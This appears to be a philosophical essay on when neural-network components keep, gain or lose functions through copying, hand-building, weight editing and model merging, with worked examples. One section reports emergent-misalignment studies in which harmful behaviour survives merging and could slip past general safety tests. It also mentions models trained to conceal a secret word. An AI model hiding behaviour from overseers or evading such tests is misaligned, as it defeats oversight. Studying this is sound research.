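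Selection-based theorists need an account of how copies keep their functions, because nearly every network in use is a copy. Developers save the weights after training, send them to other machines and load them again whenever they restart a server. If copying destroyed functions, selection-based theories would apply to almost no network in use.

Copying doesn't give every component a function. People may make many copies of a unit that contributes nothing because they want the rest of the network. But their choices can be a further source of selection. If people prefer one model to another because a certain layer makes it faster or more accurate, that layer has spread because of its effect, even if its weights were random and training never changed them.

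### A copy with one corrupted weight

Computers normally store the sign of a weight in a single bit. Suppose the trained boat network has a unit U that switches on only for boats, and a weight of 0.98 connects it to the output. The network outputs "boat" if the score is above 0.5. During a download, a fault flips the sign bit, so the weight in the copy is −0.98.

When U switches on for a boat, the score in the original is 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, and the network answers "boat". In the copy the score is −0.98, and the network answers "no boat". U stays off for pictures of kitchens, so both networks score them at 0 and answer correctly. On a test with 500 boats and 500 kitchens, the original gets all 1,000 right and the copy gets 500 right.

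If the component is U together with its outgoing connection, then training strengthened it because it raised the score on boat pictures. The component in the copy still descends from the original, since U's incoming weights are intact and the faulty weight keeps its original size, 0.98. It therefore inherits the function of raising the boat score. It lowers the score instead, so it malfunctions, even in Neander's strict sense, which requires that it *cannot* do what earlier versions survived by doing.

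A random file might match this damaged copy, including the minus sign. It would get the same half of the pictures right, but on the selection-based view nothing in it would have malfunctioned, because none of its components would have inherited a function. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* makes a similar point about Swampwoman, who resembles Millikan but whose brain corresponds poorly to the world. We aren't inclined to say that Swampwoman has many false beliefs, because her "concepts" don't seem to be about anything in particular. If someone scrambled Millikan's own brain into the same condition, we would be more inclined to say that Millikan had false beliefs about her family and her cats.

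Intuition favours history here, whereas it counted against history in the original story. The contrast matters because a theory of malfunction mainly has to deal with things that don't work. One of Millikan's main complaints in *In Defense of Proper Functions* is that theories that leave out history deal badly with items that can't perform their functions.

It is unclear how much damage an inherited function can survive. If the fault had replaced every weight in the component with a random number, hardly anything in the copy would depend on the original component. One could then say that the copy lacked the component, rather than that the component malfunctioned. The copying program would have malfunctioned either way, since it was supposed to reproduce every number and didn't.

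### Networks that nobody trained

A hand-built network has no training history from which its parts could inherit functions. People can write its weights directly or have a compiler produce them. Tracr, for example, turns programs into weights for a transformer, the usual design for language models. The programs are written in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do. Hand-built networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers already know how they work.

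One example is a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers whose total is less than 100. For 47 + 38, its input is the digits 4, 7, 3 and 8.

1. One attention head divides its attention equally between the two ones digits and ignores the rest. Its output is their average, 7.5, which a weight of 2 turns into the ones total, u = 15. The builder sets the head's weights so that its attention depends only on the positions of the digits.
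2. Another head does the same for the tens digits and gives t = 7.
3. Two units calculate the carry, c = max(0, u − 9) − max(0, u − 10). Here c = 6 − 5 = 1. For whole numbers, c is 0 whenever u is 9 or less and 1 whenever u is 10 or more.
4. The ones digit of the answer is u − 10c = 5, and the tens digit is t + c = 8.
5. To write a digit x, the network gives each possible digit d a score of 2dx − d², which is highest when d equals x. For x = 5, the digit 5 scores 25, while 4 and 6 each score 24. The network writes 85.

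This construction uses no data, objective or weight updates, so its components meet none of the three conditions for a selection-based function that comes from training. But its builder can say exactly what each part is for, so Hurshman's objection that engineers lack beliefs about the components of opaque networks doesn't apply.

Suppose the builder mistakenly uses 8 and 9 in the third step instead of 9 and 10. The network now also carries when the ones digits add up to nine. For 24 + 35, it calculates a ones digit of −1 and a tens digit of 6. The last step turns −1 into 0, the nearest digit, so the network outputs 60 instead of 59. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of ones digits add up to nine, and the network gets only those sums wrong.

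### Scoring and malfunctioning

Anyone can score this network as an adder, or as something else, without asking where its weights came from. If someone tests the correct version on multiplication with the hundred pairs of single digits, it gets two right, because only 0 and 0, and 2 and 2, have the same sum and product. No component has malfunctioned in the other ninety-eight cases, since nothing in the network was supposed to multiply. The faulty adder adds ninety of the hundred pairs of ones digits correctly, but it may well contain a malfunctioning part. We can't tell from the scores which standard, if any, the network was supposed to meet.

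The view that functions come from design and use settles this most directly. The builder designed the network to add and its two carry units to signal totals of ten or more. If the builder meant to type 9 and 10 but typed 8 and 9, the carry units fail to do what the design requires. If the builder wrongly believed that nine should carry, the units match the design and the error is in the design, as in the factorial program. In both cases the whole network fails to do what the builder wanted.

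If a selection-based theory counts only training as selection, neither mistake is a malfunction. But the adder could derive its functions from its builder's intentions, as Millikan's failed can opener does from its inventor's. Papineau mentions a similar reply about the silicon implant, before the story replaces the implant with a chance replica. On this reply, the selection-based theory would give the same result for the adder as the design-based view, although the norm would come from the builder's evolutionary past and learning, not from anything that happened to the weights.

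Shea's theory explicitly includes design. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan 2020) sets out Shea's definition of a "task function". A system has the task function of producing an output if it produces that output in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if either the output is a stabilised function or someone intentionally designed the system to produce it. The correct adder satisfies this definition without any training. The faulty adder seems to as well, because it still gives correct sums for many inputs. But if a builder made so many mistakes that the network got every sum wrong, it would not robustly produce sums, and so would not have the task function of adding. The definition therefore excludes the worst failures, much like the theories that have trouble with failed prototypes. It also applies to what the whole system produces, so the carry units' functions would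 have to derive from their contribution to the sum.

If functions depend only on present organisation, the builder's intention doesn't matter. In Cummins's sense, the role of the faulty adder's carry units is to signal totals of nine or more. A researcher interested in addition can call this a defect, while one who wants to explain why the network writes 60 will cite the same behaviour as the units' contribution. Someone could also defend calling the network faulty on the grounds that its shortest description is "an adder with one mistake", but "a device that carries at nine" is also short and doesn't imply a mistake.

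A compiler adds another possible source of error. A programmer who writes the adder in RASP may not know which units will calculate the carry, so the programmer's beliefs can't give those units their function directly. But the compiler is supposed to produce weights that carry out each step of the program, and the units can derive a function from this, as the chameleon's new shade of brown does from the mechanism that changes its colour. If the program specifies 9 and a compiler bug makes the units produce 8, they malfunction relative to the program. If the program itself specifies 8, the units do what the compiler was supposed to make them do, and the programmer has to correct the program.

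## What hand-editing weights does to the functions of components

An edited network, unlike a hand-built one, has a training history, but someone has since changed a few of its weights on purpose. The usual aim is to change one fact that a language model gives, such as who holds an office after an election, without retraining the model. If the changed weights helped produce the old answer, we could say either that they now fail to perform their old function or that the edit has given them a new one.

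### Rewriting one entry in a memory

Many editing methods treat a matrix of weights in one layer as a memory. The matrix W turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another list, the value, written Wk. In a language model, the key is roughly the pattern of activation that the layer produces at the end of a name such as "Space Needle". The value is what the layer then adds to the model's processing, which may include the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle. To move it to Paris, an editor finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that it returns v for k. The simplest way to do this is:

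W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W returns. Multiplying this column of numbers by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a grid of the same shape as W, called a rank-one matrix. Dividing by kᵀk, the sum of the key's squared numbers, scales the correction so that the edited W returns v for the key k.

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key is (1, 0) and the editor wants the value (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1) and kᵀk is 1, so W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0).

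But W′ also changes the values for other keys. For the key (0.6, 0.8), W returned (0.6, 0.8), and W′ returns (0, 1.4). The edit shifts the value for any key q by the gap multiplied by (kᵀq)/(kᵀk), which measures how much q overlaps with the edited key k. Here the overlap is 0.6, so the shift is (−0.6, 0.6). Only keys that don't overlap with k, such as (0, 1), keep their old values.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, that protects the keys a layer often meets:

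W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises a sample of keys by multiplying each key, written as a column, by the same key written as a row, and adding up the results. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. This change alters the values for the sampled keys less than any other change that makes the matrix return v for k.

If the sample contains only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75). The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It returns (0, 1) for (1, 0) and still returns (0.6, 0.8) for (0.6, 0.8). The simpler edit left the output for the key (0, 1) unchanged, but this edit changes it to (0.75, 0.25). ROME has moved the damage to a key outside the sample, so whoever chooses the sample also decides which old values are worth keeping.

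Meng and colleagues tested ROME by making 7,500 separate edits to the language model GPT-2 XL, using a collection of false statements called CounterFact. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was the more probable one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Among later methods that build on ROME, MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit confines edits to directions that hardly affect the model's existing knowledge.

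### Side effects and malfunctions

In the worked example, the simpler edit changed the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This is a side effect, because the editor meant to change the value for a different key. It also gives the matrix a new causal role, because the matrix now contributes something else when this key occurs. Whether it is a malfunction depends on what the matrix was supposed to return for this key, which in turn depends on what the key stands for.

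*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes edits that give the musician Prince a new sibling. If (0.6, 0.8) is the key for his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, then its value should change too, and the only fault is that it has not become (0, 1). If it is the key for another musician, its value should have stayed the same. Training strengthened the weights for returning the old value, users still want the answer that value produced, and nobody meant to change it. The selection-based view and the view based on design and use therefore agree that the matrix malfunctions for that musician. This verdict is clearer than the one for Prince himself, because the editor did mean to change the answer about him.

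Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does not do what it is supposed to do, and *misfunctions* if it does what it is supposed to do but also has unintended and undesirable effects. The edited matrix misfunctions relative to the editor's aim and dysfunctions relative to the other musician. Floridi and colleagues would presumably blame the editor's design for both, since they deny that software, considered as a type, can dysfunction. De Haas and Houkes object that this denial presupposes "complete control". Their objection seems to apply well to editing, because an editor who calculates every new weight controls the numbers but not their effects on all the other keys the layer will receive.

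For some facts, nobody can say what the edited model should answer. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains that an edit that changes the president of the United States should also change the First Lady but not the capital or the currency. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, it is much less clear whether the model should still say it was built for Seattle's World's Fair. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists edits with many unknown consequences among twelve open problems for the field. When an edit's consequences are unsettled, the editor's intention doesn't determine what the model should answer, so it is hard to call a changed answer a malfunction relative to that intention.

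### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

An edit can replace a component's function of recalling "Seattle" only if the component had that function. Meng and colleagues looked for such components by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring them in the middle layers at the end of the name had a strong effect, so they edited those layers.

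In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew and tried to change each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, and so scores 87.5 per cent. The editing method ROME averaged above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some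 do."

Tracing results can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20. Tracing may be a better guide to a broad region than to a single layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and trial edits pointed to the early and middle layers at the end of the subject's name, though the best layers for editing did not exactly match the traced ones.

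Similar doubts arise for attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a model with 1,024 heads on questions that invite common misconceptions. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple adjustment to those heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of adjustment to random heads did much less. But when they used training to find the best adjustment for each set, the random heads did about as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and adjusting any one of five of them was enough to get a similar result. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can take on a causal role, but it doesn't show that the component had this role before.

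Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, moved weights between models to find where training had put an ability. They paired a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, copied one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base, and ran both models on the same input. They then scored an internal state associated with following the instruction and measured how much of the gap between the two models the copied weights had closed. If this state scores 0.2 in the base, 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after the copying, the component has closed 0.1 of a gap of 0.5, or a fifth. Patching activations, by contrast, can pick out a component that only passes on what earlier components have computed.

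On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out single units in early layers. Disabling a few of these heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them to the base model recovered little of the ability, and restoring the early units recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the units are probably the source of the ability and that the heads collect and pass on the signal.

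Weight patching bears more directly on selection-based functions than a successful ROME edit does, because it copies weights that training changed. But it only finds differences between two models, so it can't locate an ability that the base model already had. It also doesn't show which effect led training to change the weights.

### How well edits hold

Edits are less reliable than the early results suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions. Across six editing methods on a version of Llama 2, the edited models got an average of 38.5 per cent of these questions right, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96 per cent. The earlier evaluations fed the model the correct words as it wrote its answer, and ignored anything it wrote beyond the length of the correct answer. In one comparison using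 ROME on Llama 3, 95.4 per cent of answers passed when cut to that length, but only 47.8 per cent passed when the model had to end the answer itself. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it, so the edited entry had apparently performed its function and the model failed afterwards, by not stopping.

An edited model can also go back to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, describe a model edited to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden. It answers "Trump" to the plain question but "Biden" if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. In one of their tests, a model edited with the AlphaEdit method gave the new answer to every plain question, but went back to the old one in 72.5 per cent of cases when a Wikipedia summary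 of the old answer came first. They had selected cases prone to this, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in general. They traced the problem partly to attention heads in later layers, which the edits had not changed and which still encoded the old answer.

A fact edited into a model carries over to some related questions but not others. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 single edits about well-known subjects. Edits made with AlphaEdit always carried over to other names for the subject. They carried over to 48.2 per cent of questions that build on the new fact, such as the profession of Prince's new sibling, but to none that reach the subject indirectly, such as who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also tests edits with negated questions, to which the new answer would be wrong, and concludes that most apparent successes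 come from a shortcut to the target word.

Repeated edits do more damage. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent, and to 0.2 per cent or less for ROME and MEMIT. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found a less obvious harm. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, a version of Qwen2.5-7B did only slightly worse on a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 62.75 to 60.5 per cent. But its accuracy on questions about unedited facts, with correct, outdated and misleading documents supplied, fell from 59.2 to 45.4 per cent.

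MEMIT had changed five matrices. When Anand applied only one of the five changes, the model weighed documents much as it had before the edit. Undoing any one change removed only about half of the effect. So no single matrix is the broken part. But a set of weights can also be a component, so the five matrices could be said to malfunction together.

This damage may come from particular editing methods rather than from editing itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace much of it to edits disrupting the directions in which a matrix has its largest effects. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved far more of the models' general abilities. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead restricts edits to a memory that stores entries for short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model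 kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks.

### Correcting an error

Suppose a model learned from inaccurate text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training strengthened certain weights because they helped predict that text. Someone then edits those weights so that the model answers "Canberra".

On the selection-based view, whether an edited component malfunctions depends on how we pick it out. If the component is the whole matrix, training kept it for thousands of effects, including helping to predict "Sydney". The matrix is still there but no longer has that effect, so it seems to malfunction because someone corrected it. If the component is only the entry for Australia, the editor has replaced it with a new one, so the old entry no longer exists and can't malfunction.

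The second description is more plausible, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why a fault doesn't replace a component too. The flipped sign in the copied boat network reversed a unit's effect, but the unit kept its inherited function. The difference seems to be that the editor chose the new value because it leads to "Canberra", whereas the fault had nothing to do with boats. On Millikan's account, the new entry can derive a function from the editor's intention, as the failed can opener did from its inventor's. If the developers then compare the two versions and keep the edited one because its answer is better, the entry also has a short history of selection.

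A new function doesn't always cancel an old one, though. Replacing a worn gear in a clock restores the clock's performance by the same standard as before, whereas turning a railway carriage into a café changes the standard, because nobody expects the café to travel. Even then, the carriage's brakes may still have their old function of stopping it from rolling. Similarly, an edited matrix keeps its functions for all the facts that nobody meant to change.

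The edit is a repair if the entry for Australia was supposed to give the country's capital, and a conversion if the entry was only supposed to help predict the training text. How we should describe the edit therefore depends on whether language models have functions directed at the world or only at text, which is disputed. On the view that functions come from design and use, the edit is a repair for anyone who uses the model to learn geography. On the view that present organisation is enough for a function, the edit only changes the entry's causal role, and we call it a repair because we prefer the new role.

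### Inserting a falsehood

Researchers sometimes insert falsehoods to test how deeply a model absorbs them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, including that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350. They compared AlphaEdit with further training on 40,000 invented documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim, but the model failed to apply it in indirect tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. The model trained on the documents usually applied the claim and defended it in debate, though claims that contradicted basic science were fragile.

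An entry that returns 450 performs its deployment function relative to the researchers' plan, but it fails relative to the plan of someone who wants to bake a cake, even if the researchers' experiment was a good one. This doesn't settle which plan should take priority.

On the selection-based view, training on the documents strengthened some components because they helped to predict "450", so those components have that function and perform it while misinforming the user. AlphaEdit's change was calculated rather than strengthened by training for producing "450", so any function it has must come from the researchers' intention or from a later decision to keep it. This distinction seems less arbitrary because the two models don't always give the same answers. Training that rewards the same claim in thousands of settings tends to connect it with much else in the model, which a calculated edit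 may not do.

If the component's function is instead to carry information about how to bake cakes, it misrepresents the temperature after either method, and the researchers succeed by making it do so.

### When an edit fails

Suppose an editor changes a model's weights to make it answer "Canberra", but it still answers "Sydney". If the change was too weak, the old entry may still have its original function and perform it, even though it doesn't do what the editor intended.

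Whether it *has* that new job is harder to say. By the two-step definition, an entry that does nothing to make "Canberra" more likely has no deployment function. The editor's intention could give it a function instead. The engineers who built the speech network had no plans for individual units, but this editor chose particular weights and meant them to return a particular value, so Hurshman's objection about missing beliefs has little force here. Houkes and Vermaas would still ask whether the editor had good reason to expect success, and the published scores of about 96 per cent gave a weaker reason than they seemed to.

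In a relapse like the one from Trump to Biden, by contrast, the edited entry may have worked. The later attention heads that bring back "Biden" are doing what training presumably strengthened them to do. On the selection-based view they don't malfunction, even though they defeat the editor's purpose, so the whole model can fail without a malfunction in any component that training shaped.

Sometimes an edit destroys the old answer without producing the new one, and the model replies with nonsense. The entry then does neither the job training gave it nor the job the editor intended, so we can call this a malfunction without deciding whether the edit replaced the old function. Only someone who recognises no norms beyond our present interests would describe it merely as a new causal role.

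### Training after the edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, and this can undo the edit even if the new training data doesn't mention the edited fact. In the worked example, the simpler edit left a matrix that returns (0, 1) for (1, 0) and (0, 1.4) for (0.6, 0.8). Suppose further training uses only the second key, (0.6, 0.8), and teaches the matrix to return it unchanged again. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 and a squared-error loss does this exactly, giving a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52). For the edited key (1, 0), the matrix now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so repairing the side effect has undone more than a third of the edit.

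In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues measured such losses across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. In one case, they made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, of which 93.2 per cent succeeded, and then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions. Success fell to 50.5 per cent with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and to 24.4 per cent with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes in directions that hardly affect the model's other outputs, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits without raising the training loss. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that facts from pre-training survive better than edited ones. It suggests that pre-training presents a fact in many wordings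 and spreads it over several layers, while an edit often relies on one wording and a few layers.

An edited entry that survives further training gains a selection-based function only if it survives partly because of its effect. If the new data never involve Australia or any key that overlaps with Australia's, the entry lasts because nothing disturbed it. If the data include questions about Australia's capital, any drift away from "Canberra" raises the loss, and training pushes the entry back. If that entry later fails, it no longer does what training kept it for.

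Cheng and colleagues also found edits that began to work only after fine-tuning on unrelated data. In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits from 77.9 to 81.2 per cent. On the selection-based view, these late successes are lucky accidents, because fine-tuning did not favour the edits for the answers they produced. But the editor intended those answers, and could reasonably say that the entries had started to do what they were supposed to do.

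## What merging networks does to the functions of components

Merging recalculates almost every weight in a network at once, and nobody decides what any particular weight should do afterwards, whereas an editor changes a few weights and usually knows what each change should do. Developers merge networks because they can combine, for example, a mathematics model with a code model in minutes, without training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than either parent. But each component of the merged model derives from a component in every parent, and those components may have had different functions.

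### How merging works

The simplest method is to average the parents' weights. For N parents with weights θ₁ to θ_N:

merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

Task arithmetic is for parents that developers fine-tuned from the same base model, with weights θ₀. Each parent has a task vector, τ = θ − θ₀, which records how fine-tuning changed every weight. The merge adds scaled task vectors to the base:

merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

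The coefficients λ₁, λ₂, … set how much of each parent's change goes into the merge. If they are all 1/N, the result is the plain average of the N parents. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the base, 0.9 in parent A and 0.3 in parent B. The plain average is 0.6. The parents' changes from the base are 0.4 and −0.2, so task arithmetic with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Two popular methods are meant to reduce conflicts between the changes. TIES discards the smallest changes, chooses one sign for each weight and combines only the changes with that sign. Here it would probably keep 0.4 and drop −0.2. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

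### Two units in opposite orders

Averaging can destroy an ability that both parents have. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Parent A uses two such units to calculate the size of a number x, ignoring its sign:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In parent A, unit 1 has an incoming weight of 1 and is active for positive numbers, while unit 2 has an incoming weight of −1 and is active for negative ones. Both have outgoing weights of 1, so the network's output is the sum of theirs. For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3. Parent B has the same two units in the opposite order, so both parents give the same output for every x.

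In the averaged network, units 1 and 2 each have an incoming weight of 0, the average of 1 and −1. Neither unit ever switches on, so the merged network returns 0 for every x. If someone reorders B's units before averaging, the weights match and the merged network returns |x| again.

When the two networks are averaged unequally, the size of the error depends on the proportions. If B's weights make up a share λ of the average and A's make up the rest, unit 1's incoming weight is 1 − 2λ, and the merged network returns |1 − 2λ| × |x|. With a quarter from B, every answer is half what it should be. With more than half from B, unit 1 responds to negative numbers instead of positive ones.

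Larger networks have far more equivalent orderings of their units. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the number as (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800. When two networks were trained separately, alignment methods search for the ordering of one network's units that best matches the other's. Networks fine-tuned from the same base usually don't need this step because pre-training has already tied each unit to a role (Song and Zheng, 2026).

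### What the failed unit is supposed to do

If training produced both parents, then on the selection-based view unit 1's function is to pass on positive numbers in A and negative numbers in B. Unit 1 of the failed merge descends equally from both, so giving it only one of these functions would be arbitrary. If its function were to do both, its activation would have to rise as x moved away from zero in either direction, which no single ReLU unit with one input can do. But if it has no function, the merge gets every answer except 0 wrong even though none of its parts malfunctions.

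It may be better to treat the two units as one component. In both parents, training kept the pair because it returned |x|, and the order of the units made no difference. If the merged pair inherits this function, it malfunctions, although neither unit has a definite function of its own. A similar description fits Anand's five edited matrices, none of which was the broken part.

It is debatable whether the pair inherits the function. On Millikan's account of copying, a difference in the original would have led to the same difference in the copy. The outgoing weights pass this test in a way, since if both parents had outgoing weights of 2, the merge would too. The incoming weights fail it, since the merge's would still be 0 if both parents' were doubled. So the merge has preserved only half of the pair's structure, and, as with badly damaged copies, there is no obvious point at which the inherited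 function disappears. The pair could also derive a function from the intention of whoever made the merge, who presumably wanted it to return |x|.

### Shared and unshared behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used this effect in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* to test what merging preserves. They took two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Both versions also gave harmful answers to general questions.

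Zhou and Rodolà merged the two versions in different proportions and compared how often each merge gave harmful general answers with the weighted average for its parents. If the parents give such answers 40 and 20 per cent of the time, the average for an equal merge is 30 per cent. An equal merge that gives them 27 per cent of the time has therefore retained 90 per cent of the behaviour. In both model families they tested, merges retained between 83 and 96 per cent, whatever the proportions.

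They then merged the medical version with a harmless version fine-tuned on an unrelated task. A little over three quarters of the harmful general behaviour remained when the harmless version made up a tenth of the mixture, and about 1 per cent remained when the two were mixed equally.

This result seems to support the idea that a merge inherits what its parents share. But training strengthened weights because they helped produce bad medical or financial advice, not harmful general answers, so the general behaviour looks like a side effect, like the sound of a heart. One general tendency to give harmful answers may also have produced the bad medical advice. In that case training did strengthen the tendency, and the question of what it was strengthened *for* resembles the one about boats and water. The experiment shows that an effect is more likely to survive merging when the parents share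 it, whether or not the effect is a function.

When models were mixed with a harmless version, the behaviour that training had rewarded lasted longer than the general harmful behaviour. In a mixture with 40 per cent of the harmless version, one of the medical models kept 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its general harmful behaviour. The trained behaviour lasted significantly longer in 22 of 28 such comparisons, and the general behaviour lasted significantly longer in none. Zhou and Rodolà found that the weights encode the trained behaviour more redundantly. When they kept a random 60 per cent of the weight changes, between a fifth and a third of the trained behaviour remained, but never more than about a tenth of the general behaviour. A developer who merges a suspect model with harmless ones and tests only for general harm could therefore miss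 the bad medical advice.

Their other experiment merged two activation oracles, which are models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The oracles were asked to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, which none of them had trained to do. Neither parent did this well, getting at most 9.5 per cent right, while the jointly trained oracle got 23.7 per cent. The merges of the two parents scored between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent.

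Zhou and Rodolà explain the gap by comparing weight changes. In one model, the best mixture of the parents' changes reproduced only 37 per cent of the jointly trained oracle's change, measured by its squared size. When they added only the remaining part to the base model, the model scored zero. When they added that part gradually to the best mixture, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7 to 23.7 per cent. On the selection-based view, a merged model that can't name the word isn't failing at anything it inherited, and even in the jointly trained oracle the ability was a by-product.

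### Carrying information without having that function

A merge can also contain information that its parents lack. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with versions specialised in mathematics or code. They tested the merges with ordinary tests of reasoning and knowledge, and with probing. Probing means training a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that property.

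The best merges mostly scored between their parents on the ordinary tests, but merges often did better than both parents on the probes, especially on word forms and sentence structure. Nearly all the merges with the mathematics version did so. Even for this grammatical information, probe results and ordinary test scores had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.33. Sigrist and Waldis probed only the last layer and used one family of models, so the pattern may not hold for other layers or model families.

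One possible explanation is that each parent makes its own errors in tracking grammar and that averaging the parents cancels some of them, as averaging the readings of two noisy thermometers would. If so, and if training gave the parents' activations the function of tracking plurals, the merged network may have inherited that function and may perform it better. Better performance doesn't require a new function, since a heart can pump better than its ancestors' hearts and still have the same function.

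But a successful probe doesn't establish that anything has such a function, because the classifier is not part of the network. The information it detects may not affect the network's output, in which case the activations would fail Harding's requirement that the network use that information. If the merged network carries extra information that it never uses, losing this information would not be a malfunction.

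### Predicting and locating a failed merge

We might expect to find the malfunctioning part of a failed merge where its parents' changes conflict. Lee and colleagues measure this conflict at each weight as the variance of the changes, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. In the |x| example, if the incoming weights are 0 in the base, the changes to unit 1's incoming weight are 1 and −1. The average of their squares is 1 and the square of their average is 0, so the variance is 1. Reordering B's units reduces the variance to 0.

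Lee and colleagues combine the average variance, I, with the number of parents, K, and the scale of the merge, c:

score = c × √(I / K)

They predict a collapse if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule identified five of the seven collapses among their twenty-two merges and gave no false alarms. They made fourteen of the predictions before testing the merges, and twelve of those were correct.

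In one collapse that the score missed, a code model merged with its own instruction-tuned version averaged 39.3 per cent on six tests, compared with 68.1 for the base model. The score was only a tenth of the threshold because the parents were so similar. The merge added only half of the parents' average change to the base, so it probably lost much of what they shared, without any conflict between them. The overall size of the changes also separated collapses from harmless merges about as well as the variance did, so the score may work largely because it reflects how far the parents have moved from the base.

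Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested more directly whether interaction between the parents' changes causes collapse. He ran the same prompt through the base model, the base with A's change, the base with B's change, and the base with both. The interaction at any point in the network is:

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + base

In the |x| example, suppose the incoming weights start at 0 and we add half of each parent's change. For x = 2, A's half alone gives activations of 1 and 0, B's half alone gives 0 and 1, and both together give 0 and 0. The interaction is −1 in each unit. Subtracting it repairs this merge completely, because the activations become 1 and 1, which add up to the correct answer, 2.

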